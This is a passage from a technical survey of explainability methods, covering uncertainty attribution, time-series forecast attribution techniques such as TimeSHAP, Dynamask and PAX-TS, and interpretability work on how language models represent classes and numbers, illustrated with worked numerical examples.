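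Bley and colleagues also studied forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. The explanation attributed the uncertainty to a combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight. This suggested that the difference between demand and renewable production drives the uncertainty, and over the whole month the ensemble disagreed more when that difference was low. Bley and colleagues think this reveals something about price volatility, since fossil-fuel plants may sell below cost to avoid shutting down. But the ensemble was trained only on data from 2019, so it may have disagreed partly because those data included few examples of such extreme wind. The distinction between disagreement among models and volatility matters even more for share returns, where ten networks can agree on a forecast of +0.4% although nobody can predict most of tomorrow's movement.

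Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, warn that the covariance method requires attributions that conserve the prediction and do not vary at random. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP give slightly different scores on each run, which the method would count as uncertainty in the model. In tests on wine ratings and handwritten digits, gradient-based attributions were more consistent than those that alter the inputs, and they more reliably registered uncertainty that the researchers had deliberately added. Agreement was low overall, and the researchers conclude that no single measure of quality is sufficient.

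### Calibrated explanations

*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ordinary model that predicts one number. The method sets aside some cases, records the model's errors on them and adds these errors to each new prediction. If the prediction is +0.4% and the four recorded errors are −1.5, −0.5, +0.3 and +1.2, the possible outcomes are −1.1%, −0.1%, +0.7% and +1.6%. Two of the four are below zero, so the estimated probability of a loss is about one half. A few hundred errors give a usable distribution that provides the median, an interval or the probability of falling below any threshold.

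To score an input feature, the method changes its value, averages the resulting predictions and subtracts this average from the original prediction. In one example, the median predicted price of a Californian house is about $285,000, with a 90% interval from $215,000 to $370,000. The house's northern location lowers the predicted price by about $95,000, and the area's relatively high income raises it by about $60,000. Each score can have its own interval. Because the method changes one feature at a time, the scores need not add up, and Löfström and colleagues caution that they differ in meaning from SHAP values.

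If the user sets a threshold, the scores measure changes in the probability of falling below it. This answers the question about the trading fee without training a classifier, although each new threshold requires recalibration.

By default, though, calibrated explanations cannot show what widens a forecast. They add the same errors to every prediction, which shifts the distribution without changing its width, so a calm day and a turbulent one get equally wide intervals. To vary the width, the user must supply an estimate of how difficult each case is, such as the size of the errors on similar cases. The intervals are also guaranteed to be valid only if the recorded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Share returns are not exchangeable, because they have long calm and turbulent periods. The intervals for individual input features lack this guarantee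 even for exchangeable cases, because they rely on artificial inputs.

*ConformaDecompose* (2026) gradually restricts the recorded errors to cases similar to the new one and measures how far the interval shrinks. A large reduction suggests that the interval was wide because the errors came from a mix of easy and difficult cases. The method diagnoses the calibration and is not intended to measure the true shares of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

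### Uncertainty over several steps

When a model predicts several days at once, an input feature can affect how the days depend on each other without affecting any single day. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend the entropy method to such forecasts in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. They attribute three quantities to the input features: the entropy of each day separately, the entropy of each day given the days before it, and the joint entropy of the whole forecast. A feature's scores for the second quantity add up to its score for the third. Subtracting its joint score from the sum of its separate scores shows how much the feature strengthens the dependence between days.

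In a synthetic test with four steps, an input feature that controlled only the correlation scored zero on every separate step but dominated the dependence scores, while a feature that controlled only the mean scored zero throughout. Koenen and colleagues also explained forecasts of bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. reduced overall uncertainty and made the blocks depend more strongly on each other.

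Koenen and colleagues also compared two forecasting models, Chronos and the older DeepAR, on electricity use. The models were almost equally accurate, but dependence between steps accounted for a much larger share of the attributions in Chronos. They propose this share as a measure of how much joint structure a model has learned. The direction of the difference between the models seems reliable, but its size does not, because the two methods used to estimate entropy disagreed substantially on Chronos.

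Joint entropy can also mislead about risk. Suppose the returns on two days each have a standard deviation of 1.5%, and an input feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.8. The joint entropy falls by 0.51, because the first day's return now helps predict the second's. But the standard deviation of the two-day total rises from 2.1% to 2.8%, because a low return on the first day now tends to be followed by a low return on the second. Someone who holds the share for both days should therefore attribute the spread of the total return, which gives this feature a positive score.

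## Attributing a forecast to past values of a series

The share model has so far received one return, one volatility and one volume. Most forecasting models instead receive a history of each variable, such as the trading volume on each of the past 20 days. The volume three days ago is then a separate input feature.

A single value in a time series often means less than a single word in a text. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) gives the example of a model that recommends selling a security just after its price peaks. The model needs three consecutive prices to detect a peak. An attribution method that treats those prices as unrelated inputs ignores their order, which determines whether they form a peak. The forecast is often a series too, so one past value can affect each future step differently.

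### Past steps, variables and future steps

If a model uses T past steps of D variables to forecast H future steps of one variable, there are T × D × H possible attributions. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains models that forecast the temperature in Jena for the next 24 hours from the past 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables. Each model has 24 × 14 = 336 input features, and each feature has a score for each of the 24 future hours, so one forecast has 8,064 scores. A model that forecast all 14 variables would have 112,896 scores.

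There are too many scores to read, so most explanations add them up, which can make opposite effects cancel out. Suppose the share model forecasts tomorrow's return and the return in five days, and volume was heavy both yesterday and a week ago. The scores are in percentage points.

| | Tomorrow's return | Return in five days | Sum over both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume yesterday | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
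| Volume a week ago | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum over both days | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Summing volume's attributions over the past days gives it a score of zero for tomorrow's return, although its two values each moved that forecast by 0.20 points, in opposite directions. Summing over the forecasts hides that last week's volume lowered one forecast and raised the other. Summing absolute values gives 0.50, which avoids the cancellation but loses the direction.

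Users often ask about one part of a forecast. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, give the example of a manager who wants to know why forecast productivity is so low at 15:00. They object that an earlier method, ShapTime, measures only how each segment of the past affects the average of the whole forecast, so it cannot explain the forecast for a particular time.

### Why past values are hard to remove

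One can remove a word from a sentence by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder, but there is no obvious equivalent for a value in a series. If three hourly temperatures are 20.1, 20.4 and 20.2°C, replacing the middle one with zero creates a fall of 20 degrees and a full recovery within two hours. Replacing it with an annual average of 9°C still creates a fall of 11 degrees. A model may react strongly to the artificial jump, and the score would then measure this reaction. For a daily return, zero is a plausible value, but it still gives the model the information that the price did not move.

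Smoother replacements can mislead too. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) describes a series with regular spikes and a larger one at the end. Blurring the third spike, or replacing it with an average, breaks the regular pattern and may change the prediction a lot. Enguehard argues that the third spike is probably unimportant and that another ordinary spike would be a better replacement. But this replacement would hide the third spike's contribution if the model forecasts by averaging all past spikes.

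Some forecasters can ignore a past value, so it doesn't have to be replaced with an invented one. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) presents SHAPformer, which forecasts 168 hours of electricity demand from the previous 168. It uses attention, a mechanism that gives each hour a weight when combining information across hours. Setting an hour's weight to zero masks it, removing it from the calculation. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses similar masks with two general-purpose forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. To limit the number of runs, it groups the past into consecutive patches. With seven one-day patches, exact Shapley values need only 2⁷ = 128 runs. Masking works best if the forecaster learned to handle gaps during training. Otherwise, an input with gaps may be as unlike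 its training data as one with invented values.

### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring values in a series are often strongly correlated, so the method of filling in an absent input feature matters when computing Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values fill it in without regard to the features that are present, while conditional Shapley values use values that usually occur with those features.

Suppose a model's forecast of tomorrow's volatility equals x₁, yesterday's volatility. The model also receives x₂, the volatility of the day before that, but ignores it. Both inputs are normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and their correlation is 0.8.

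| Observed x₁ and x₂ | Forecast | Marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

In a linear model, each marginal score is the coefficient times the value minus its average, a formula given in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). For the conditional scores in the first row, knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.8. If x₂ is added first, it gets 0.8 and x₁ gets 0.2. If x₁ is added first, it gets 1 and x₂ gets nothing. The averages are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. In the second row, x₂ alone raises the expected forecast to 1.6, and x₁ then lowers it by 0.6. Averaged over both orders, x₂ gets most of the credit even though the model does not use it.

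Marginal scores have a different drawback. They require running the model on pairs of values that hardly ever occur, such as 2 followed the next day by −2, when the typical daily change is only 0.63. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when inputs are correlated, this forces the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. Such extrapolation is harmless for the linear formula but may not be for a neural network.

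Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are suited to finding which inputs the model uses, and conditional values to finding which measurements are informative. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), marginal values can help with debugging by showing whether a medical model depends on weight or on body mass index. Marginal values are also better for finding which past days a forecaster relies on, since conditional values can point to the wrong day.

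Removing one input at a time, the simplest method, also fails when inputs are correlated. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on two noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98, and measured how much accuracy it lost when they removed both. Removing values one at a time accounted for only 50% of this loss, because the model could still use the other copy. Shapley values for single values accounted for 104%. But Shapley values computed by removing a variable's whole history at once attributed about 350% to the pair, divided unevenly between the copies. The researchers suggest that removing an entire history creates inputs very different from any in the data. The score for a whole variable is therefore not simply the sum of the scores for its past values.

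### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts SHAP to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one event at a time and keep a memory of earlier events. Applying ordinary SHAP to the latest event alone would give that event all the credit, even if the memory determined the output.

TimeSHAP can remove events, variables or single values. It removes an event by replacing everything recorded at that moment with averages from the training data, and a variable by replacing its values at every step. It then runs the model on many combinations of removals and estimates the Shapley values with Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression.

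Long sequences have too many combinations of events to evaluate, so TimeSHAP groups old events together. It divides the sequence into an older and a more recent part and calculates exact Shapley values for the two, which takes only four combinations. It moves the dividing point back from the latest event until the older part's Shapley value falls below a threshold, then treats that part as a single input. With a threshold of 0.025, this reduced the median sequence length from about 139 events to 14.

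Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a classification model that estimated whether someone had taken over a bank account. On average, the latest event contributed 41% of the score and earlier events 59%. In one sequence of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed almost nothing, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 of a total score of 0.84. A login and a transaction followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise. The explanations also gave the client's age a high score, and an audit confirmed that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

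TimeSHAP's pruning may work less well for forecasts. If a monthly forecast depends on the value from a year ago, TimeSHAP can group only the months before that one. Two old values with opposite effects can also cancel out, so the group's score falls below the threshold even though both values matter.

### Learned masks

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, searches for a small set of past values that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives each value a number *m* between 0 and 1 and replaces the value with

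m × actual value + (1 − m) × moving average

If the actual value is 3 and the average of its neighbours is 2, an *m* of 0.9 gives 2.9 and an *m* of 0.1 gives 2.1. Dynamask can also blur the series or average only earlier values.

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together. For a regression model, it minimises the squared difference between the original and altered predictions. For a classifier, it minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities. A second term in the objective pushes a chosen share of the numbers towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and an optional third term discourages abrupt changes in the numbers over time. The user can repeat the search to find the smallest share that keeps the prediction within a set tolerance.

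The developers tested Dynamask on a regression formula, a classifier of synthetic data and a classifier that predicted hospital deaths from 48 hours of records, but not on a trained forecaster. The formula added up the squares of a few inputs, and recall was the share of these inputs that a method found, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 and 0.68 in two versions of the test, while integrated gradients and the other methods scored 0.14 to 0.16. However, this measure favours methods that score every relevant input close to 1. Integrated gradients correctly give low scores to inputs near zero, because they contribute little to a sum of squares.

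A mask also has no sign or unit. It can show that the past three days are enough to reproduce a forecast of +0.4%, but not whether each day raised or lowered it.

Enguehard's method, Extrmask, trains a small network to choose the replacements along with the mask. A penalty on large replacements prevents the network from copying the original series. Enguehard tested it on the same two kinds of classification, synthetic labels and hospital deaths. On the synthetic data, its average precision was 0.89, compared with 0.71 for Dynamask, and its average recall was 0.78, compared with 0.76. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements can still fall outside the distribution of real data. Its method, ContraLSP, trains the replacements to resemble contrasting examples from the dataset.

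### Integrated gradients for series

Integrated gradients usually start from a series of zeros and scale all its values up together towards the actual input. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out two problems. The series keeps its shape, so the method never measures what happens when one part changes and its surroundings do not. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

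TIMING keeps random segments of the series at their actual values and scales only the rest. The score of past value *t* is

xₜ × average over M of ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̃) / ∂xₜ dα

where M is a random choice of segments that includes *t*, and x̃ equals αx inside those segments and x everywhere else. Drawing a new M for each point on the path keeps the cost close to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

TIMING does not guarantee conservation, so its scores may not add up to the forecast. Suppose that a forecast is the product of two past values, both equal to 1. Ordinary integrated gradients give each value 0.5, which adds up to the forecast of 1. If TIMING keeps the second value fixed at 1, the first scores 1, and if it scales both, the first scores 0.5. If these two cases are equally likely, the first value scores 0.75 on average. The same holds for the second value, so the total is 1.5. This matters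 little when someone only ranks the inputs of a classifier, but the scores for a numerical forecast would no longer add up to the predicted number of degrees or percentage points.

Jang and colleagues tested TIMING only on classifiers, using two synthetic and six real datasets. They found that earlier tests had undervalued signed attributions by removing several values at once, which let opposite effects cancel. If two past values contribute +0.5 and −0.5 and two others contribute +0.1 each, removing the first pair doesn't change the output, while removing the second pair changes it by 0.2. Jang and colleagues instead removed values one by one and added up the absolute changes. By this measure, for the first 50 values removed from hospital records, TIMING scored 0.366, ordinary integrated gradients 0.342, Extrmask 0.204 and ContraLSP 0.013. TIMING's lead over integrated gradients on these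 records was about one standard error, but on sensor data from a boiler it scored twice as high as integrated gradients.

### Methods tested on forecasters

PAX-TS, which Kreuzer and colleagues designed for forecasting, raises or lowers one past value by a small percentage and its neighbours by less, so that the series stays smooth. With the standard settings, a 10% increase on one day comes with increases of about 7.8% on the adjacent days and 3.7% on the days two away, if all these days have similar values. PAX-TS then divides the change in each forecast value by the size of the alteration. The results form a matrix with one row for each past step and one column for each future step.

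On monthly rainfall, the matrix for an accurate forecaster showed clear diagonals. The forecaster's prediction for the eighth month ahead responded to rainfall 12 and 24 months before that month. A less accurate forecaster relied almost entirely on the latest month. Across 60 combinations of model and dataset, forecasters with full diagonals averaged 42% of a naive forecast's error, compared with 96% for those that relied on the latest value. Relying on the latest value is not necessarily a mistake. On exchange rates, no model did much better than the naive forecast, so even a good model may have little else to use. The matrix does not reveal the patterns a forecaster has learned internally, a limitation of input attribution that *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) points out.

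TempShap calculates a Shapley value for each past value's effect on each future step. It begins with a series of averages, restores the actual values one at a time in random order and records how the forecast changes each time. It then repeats this in the reverse order and averages the results. Each run of the model returns the whole forecast, so scoring all 24 future hours takes no more runs than scoring one.

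By default, TempShap explains the reduction in squared error rather than the forecast itself, so it requires the actual outcome. A positive score means a past value made the forecast more accurate, not higher. In synthetic series in which only certain past steps mattered, the average position of the scores was within one step of the true position. On real data, no type of model consistently relied on more recent values than the others. For one model of exchange rates, the scores varied between runs, so the detailed timing was unreliable.

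The comparison between TempShap and PAX-TS depends strongly on whether the replacement values are realistic. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked values with averages, TempShap's ranking did better than PAX-TS's in 24 of 27 runs, but in only 3 when they used values that were plausible given the rest of the series.

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) applied some of the older methods to a forecaster called MOMENT. They counted how often replacing the highest-ranked past values with an average changed the forecast for a future step clearly more than replacing other values did. Across four datasets, this happened 44% to 99% of the time with TimeSHAP, 49% to 84% with integrated gradients, and 7% to 17% with random scores. Both methods therefore seem to work on forecasts, though not equally well on every series.

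NVExplain's own method slides a window along the series and measures how much the model's internal activations change at each step. It had the highest success rate on two datasets and tied for the highest on a third. But its maps treat near and distant future steps differently only in how much weight they give to older changes, and the researchers chose to make that weight fade more slowly for more distant steps. The maps are smooth partly because of this choice, and they could not reproduce the diagonals that PAX-TS found in the rainfall forecasts.

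### Trend, season and frequency

A forecast often depends on a pattern in the series rather than on a single past value. For example, a shop's forecast for next December may depend on a yearly peak that appears in each of the past three years. Replacing one December with an average month produces an implausible series in which one year has no Christmas peak, whereas removing the seasonal pattern from all three years leaves a plausible series. Attributing the forecast to patterns also reduces the number of inputs from 36 months to a few components.

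Suppose the shop's forecast is 100 with neither trend nor season, 106 with the trend alone, 120 with the season alone and 130 with both. The trend adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. The season adds 20 or 24, so its value is 22. The two values add up to 30, the difference between the forecast with both components and the forecast with neither. These values depend on how the analyst separates the components, since a rise over the past four months could count as a new trend or as a temporary deviation.

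PAX-TS can change the trend directly. It averages the series over one seasonal period, fits a straight line, makes the line slightly steeper or flatter, and adds the difference between the two lines to the original series. It can also change the average or the variance. For one model of store transactions, changing the past average, variance or trend raised the highest forecast value more effectively than changing the past maximum did.

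A series can also be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Changing the size of the weekly wave alters the weekly pattern throughout the series and leaves the other waves untouched. Li and colleagues combine such changes with reshuffled blocks of the series to create realistic variations, then fit a short linear formula to the forecasts. The formula still scores past steps, not frequencies. This method also had a lower success rate on all four datasets than their method based on internal activations, probably because a linear formula fits the forecaster poorly. Kreuzer and colleagues describe mLSTM, which uses frequencies more directly by separating a series into frequency components and scoring each time step within each component. Frequencies suit recurring cycles better than sudden shocks, because a single spike spreads across all frequencies.

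### Forecasters that are readable by design

Some models need little or no separate explanation. DLinear forecasts each future step as a weighted sum of past values, so the contribution of a past value is its weight times the difference between the value and its baseline. If the weight is 0.3, the value 1.0 and the baseline 0.2, the contribution is 0.24. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, DLinear's error relative to a naive forecast was also lower than that of two neural networks on all three datasets, although they did not tune each model separately. Such a model is worth trying before explaining a more complicated one.

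Additive forecasters produce components that sum to the forecast. According to Kreuzer and colleagues, the interpretable version of N-BEATS outputs a trend and a seasonal pattern. For example, a user can see that the trend contributes 106 and the seasonal pattern 24 to a forecast of 130, but not which past months produced the 24, because a neural network calculates each component.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes IB-Forecast, a model whose forecast depends on the level and scale of each variable, a learned seasonal profile and a small selection of past segments. Loosening the limit on the selection lets the model use the complete history, but makes the explanation much longer.

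The claim that attention weights make a forecaster interpretable is more controversial. Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, classify attention models as interpretable because the weights come from the model itself, but acknowledge that these models would be classified differently under other definitions. The weights show how one layer combines information from different time steps. However, Crabbé and van der Schaar cite work by Jain and Wallace showing that the weights can change considerably without affecting the predictions.

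Very different attention weights can produce nearly the same output, especially in a series, because neighbouring values are so similar. For example, if a layer uses its attention weights to average two temperatures, 20.1 and 20.2°C, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 20.11°C, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 20.19°C. Attention weights also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a past value raised or lowered the forecast.

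In Li and colleagues' test, attention weights succeeded 54% of the time on weather data, compared with 7% for random scores. They succeeded 13% of the time on exchange rates and 16% on flu cases, slightly below the 17% for random scores on both. An analyst can use attention weights to choose which past steps to examine, but would need to alter those steps or calculate a gradient to find out whether they affected the forecast.

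## Finding classes and quantities inside language models

Attributing a forecast to past values shows which inputs it depends on, but not how the model represents or combines them. To find that out, researchers examine the model's internal activations, using methods developed mostly on language models. These methods often contrast two cases. Activation patching usually compares two prompts and two answers, and many probes are binary classifiers. To locate a concept, researchers often subtract the average activation without it from the average activation with it. Such methods are harder to apply when a model chooses among a hundred years or writes a temperature digit by digit.

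### Patching with two answers

The patching formula, which scores the corrupted run as 0 and the clean run as 1, works for any output measure M, not only the logit difference. Suppose the share model forecasts +0.40% with heavy volume and +0.25% with normal volume. If patching one neuron into the normal-volume run raises its forecast to +0.37%, the effect is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8. The score becomes unstable when the two runs' outputs are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

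Researchers still mostly apply the formula to pairs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses it on a network that predicts the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, but compares only rank 0 with rank 1. *reward-lens* (2026) patches reward models, which score the quality of a response with a single number. The clean run uses a preferred response, and the corrupted run uses a rejected response to the same request.

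The choice of metric M affects which components seem important. Zhang and Nanda patched the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of GPT-2 XL, which process each position in the text separately, on prompts about landmarks and other facts. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

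Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the score of the right answer. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads (parts that move information between positions) that lower the right name's score. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. They found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05% and the probability test missed both heads.

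Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so that both answers get the same logit. The difference is then 0 and the effect is 4 / 8 = 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the behaviour. They advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

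Later studies mix measures in this way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the logit difference when each answer is a single token and a difference in probabilities otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another option. It compares two whole output distributions, so it doesn't need a pair of answers. The same paper leaves KL out of its main results because rounding gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Its experiments with KL still led to similar conclusions. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that KL and a measure based on the model's internal activations selected nearly the same components. The choice of measure therefore matters less on some tasks than Zhang and Nanda's results might suggest, but one has to try several measures to know whether this is true of a given task.

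### Patching with many answers

The simplest extension is to compare the correct answer with the strongest wrong one. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) subtracts the highest logit among the other capital letters from the logit of the correct letter. The average difference is 2.22, which corresponds to the correct letter being about nine times as likely as the highest-scoring wrong letter. However, a patch can change which wrong letter scores highest, and the scores before and after the patch then compare the correct letter with different letters.

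*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead measures how the logit of the correct option changes relative to the average logit of all four options. This measure therefore also counts a component that helps the correct option by lowering the logits of the others. Like the centred logit, it does not show which wrong option gained or lost.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked all four options. They ran a model on a question whose correct answer was option A, then on the same question with that answer moved to option B. They copied the activations at the final position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In one version of the model Olmo, copying the activations at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer from A to B.

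Wiegreffe and colleagues also labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. In some cases, the usual labels A, B, C and D scored higher in the model's middle layers, although they did not appear in the question, and the correct set overtook them only in a late layer. Comparing only Q and Z would have missed this. They report both logits and probabilities, because one option's logit may rise along with those of the rest of the vocabulary.

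Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task with dozens of right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two digits above 32 make sense. No single pair of years represents this task, so they added up the probabilities on each side:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > 32 − Σ p(y) over y ≤ 32

A model that always answered 99 would score a perfect 1 without comparing any years, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharp the cut-off was by subtracting the probability of 31 from the probability of 33. Over 10,000 prompts with different start years, GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on the first measure and 0.060 on the second.

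The researchers replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, which makes almost any end year valid, and then patched individual connections between components to find the ones responsible. A few attention heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, and four late MLPs used it to favour end years after it. When only this circuit received information from the real start year, the model scored 0.727. When the circuit received 01 and everything else received the real year, the score fell to −0.366.

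Adding up probabilities solves the problem of many right answers, but the scale still flattens near its ends. If a patch raises the share of valid years from 98% to 99.8%, the probability difference rises only from 0.96 to 0.996. The log-odds of a valid year,

log( Σ e^zᵧ over valid years / Σ e^zᵧ over invalid years ),

rise by 2.3. This measure treats the two groups of years like two classes, so it keeps most of the advantages of a logit difference.

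A good score on the task does not show which mechanism produced it. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) tests DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, and measures performance by adding up the probabilities of the valid years. DistilGPT-2 lacks four of the six attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for the task, including all those that compare the years, but keeps 87.7% of the performance.

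The measure also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an accuracy of 100% on this task for GPT-2 small and 0% for the much larger Llama-3-8B. Llama splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that stops after two digits breaks the year in an unusual place, and the model mostly continues with blank space.

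Answers longer than one token cause a related problem. When a country's name has several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares only the first token of each answer. This could be badly misleading for numbers written digit by digit. For example, if a patch raises a forecast from 98 to 102, the first digit falls from 9 to 1.

### Concepts with more than two members

Researchers can often find a single direction in the activations for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a model refuses a request. They average the activations for examples with the concept and subtract the average for examples without it. With K classes, there are K(K − 1)/2 differences between pairs of class averages, or 21 for the seven days of the week. Only K − 1 of these, here six, are independent, as with contrasts between logits.

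A probe with a softmax output learns the contrasts between all the classes together. Since softmax is shift-invariant, only the differences between the probe's weight vectors affect its predictions. Calling the vector for Tuesday "the Tuesday direction" is therefore meaningful only if one also states what Tuesday is compared with.

K points generally form a simplex, a shape with K corners in K − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three points or a tetrahedron for four. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes earlier work that found simplexes in language models, with the members of a category at the corners. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a triangle for three related languages and a tetrahedron for four, both roughly perpendicular to the direction for the language family.

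The triangle alone is weak evidence, because any three points that are not on a line form one. Perpendicular directions are not very surprising either, since most pairs of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The distances are more informative, because in the same study they reflected how similar the languages are.

Some categories need fewer than K − 1 dimensions. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) notes that the days of the week tend to form a circle, which needs only two dimensions. It compares ten ways of locating concepts with many members, using four language models and six concepts, including animals, countries and days. One method takes the differences between the average activations of every pair of classes and keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation.

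To test the result, they picked random points in the space spanned by these directions and mixed them into the model's activations while it continued a neutral prompt. If the concept is animals, every continuation should mention one, and different points should produce different animals rather than always dogs.

Appapogu and colleagues got better results from a space shifted away from the origin than from a single direction or an unshifted space. Most of the advantage came from the shift. Suppose the average activations for cat, dog and horse are (5, 1, 0), (5, 0, 1) and (5, −1, −1). All three have a first coordinate of 5, so the differences between them have a first coordinate of 0. A plane through the origin built from those differences therefore contains none of the three averages. Shifting the plane by the overall average, (5, 0, 0), makes it pass through all three.

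Subtracting one class from another removes whatever the two have in common, which is a practical weakness of contrasts. For concepts with an order, such as days and years, a curve through the class averages did about as well as the best methods. But no method consistently did better than putting the request in the prompt.

### How language models represent numbers

A language model can represent a number by its size, by its digits, or by its position in repeating cycles, which can be drawn as circles. On a circle of period 10, for example, adding 1 to the number moves its position by 36 degrees, and adding 10 returns it to where it started.

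| Number | Logarithm (base 10) | Angle for period 10 | Angle for period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 252° | 144° | Odd |
| 37 | 1.57 | 252° | 144° | Odd |
| 38 | 1.58 | 288° | 216° | Even |

The logarithm puts 37 close to 38 and far from 7. The circles put 37 in the same place as 7.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A logarithmic scale, on which 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000, fitted these distances better than a linear scale at all 16 of the later layers in both models. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale.

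Cacioli contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which he says found a linear code. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes that study's probe as estimating the logarithm of the number. If so, "linear" refers to the probe's formula, not to the scale on which the model encodes numbers, and the two results barely conflict.

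The evidence for circles is harder to reconcile with a purely logarithmic code. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) ran GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and split the activations into waves. It found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a part that grows linearly with the number. Combining the line with the circles makes a helix. The position along the helix gives the number's approximate size, and the angle gives its last digit.

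Circles are useful for addition because a model can add by rotating. To add 4 to 37, it can move four steps around the period-10 circle from 7, wrapping past 9 to reach 1, the last digit of 41. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), small networks trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division compute their answers by rotation.

Wave-based probes also work on ordinary text. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used them to decode numbers from every layer of six language models, and found that they were not systematically worse than other kinds of probe in any of the models. For calculations with three-digit numbers, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) projected the activations onto a plane and read the answer from the angle. This method recovered the model's output accurately in the deeper layers, while linear probes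 did poorly. A linear formula cannot correctly decode digits arranged in a circle, because the value drops from 9 to 0 between neighbouring points.

Cacioli's data do not rule out such waves. He planned to look for them only if the logarithmic model fitted badly, which never happened. His numbers were also poorly suited to finding them, because all those above 10 except 15 are multiples of ten, which share the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. A model could combine a logarithmic scale for size with circles for the digits, and each study would then find the part that its numbers and probe could reveal.

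The codes may also depend on how a model was trained. *Convergent Evolution* finds waves in all the models it examines, but a linear probe can separate the numbers only in models with certain training data, network designs, tokenisers and training algorithms. In models trained only on addition, how the tokeniser splits numbers determines whether waves appear. A probe that works on one language model may therefore fail on another that is equally good at arithmetic.

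### Why a high R-squared is not enough

R-squared measures how much of the variation in a quantity a probe explains, with 1 being a perfect fit. Suppose two neurons in a share model both hold the volatility, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second neuron has an R-squared of 1, but changing that neuron doesn't affect the forecast.

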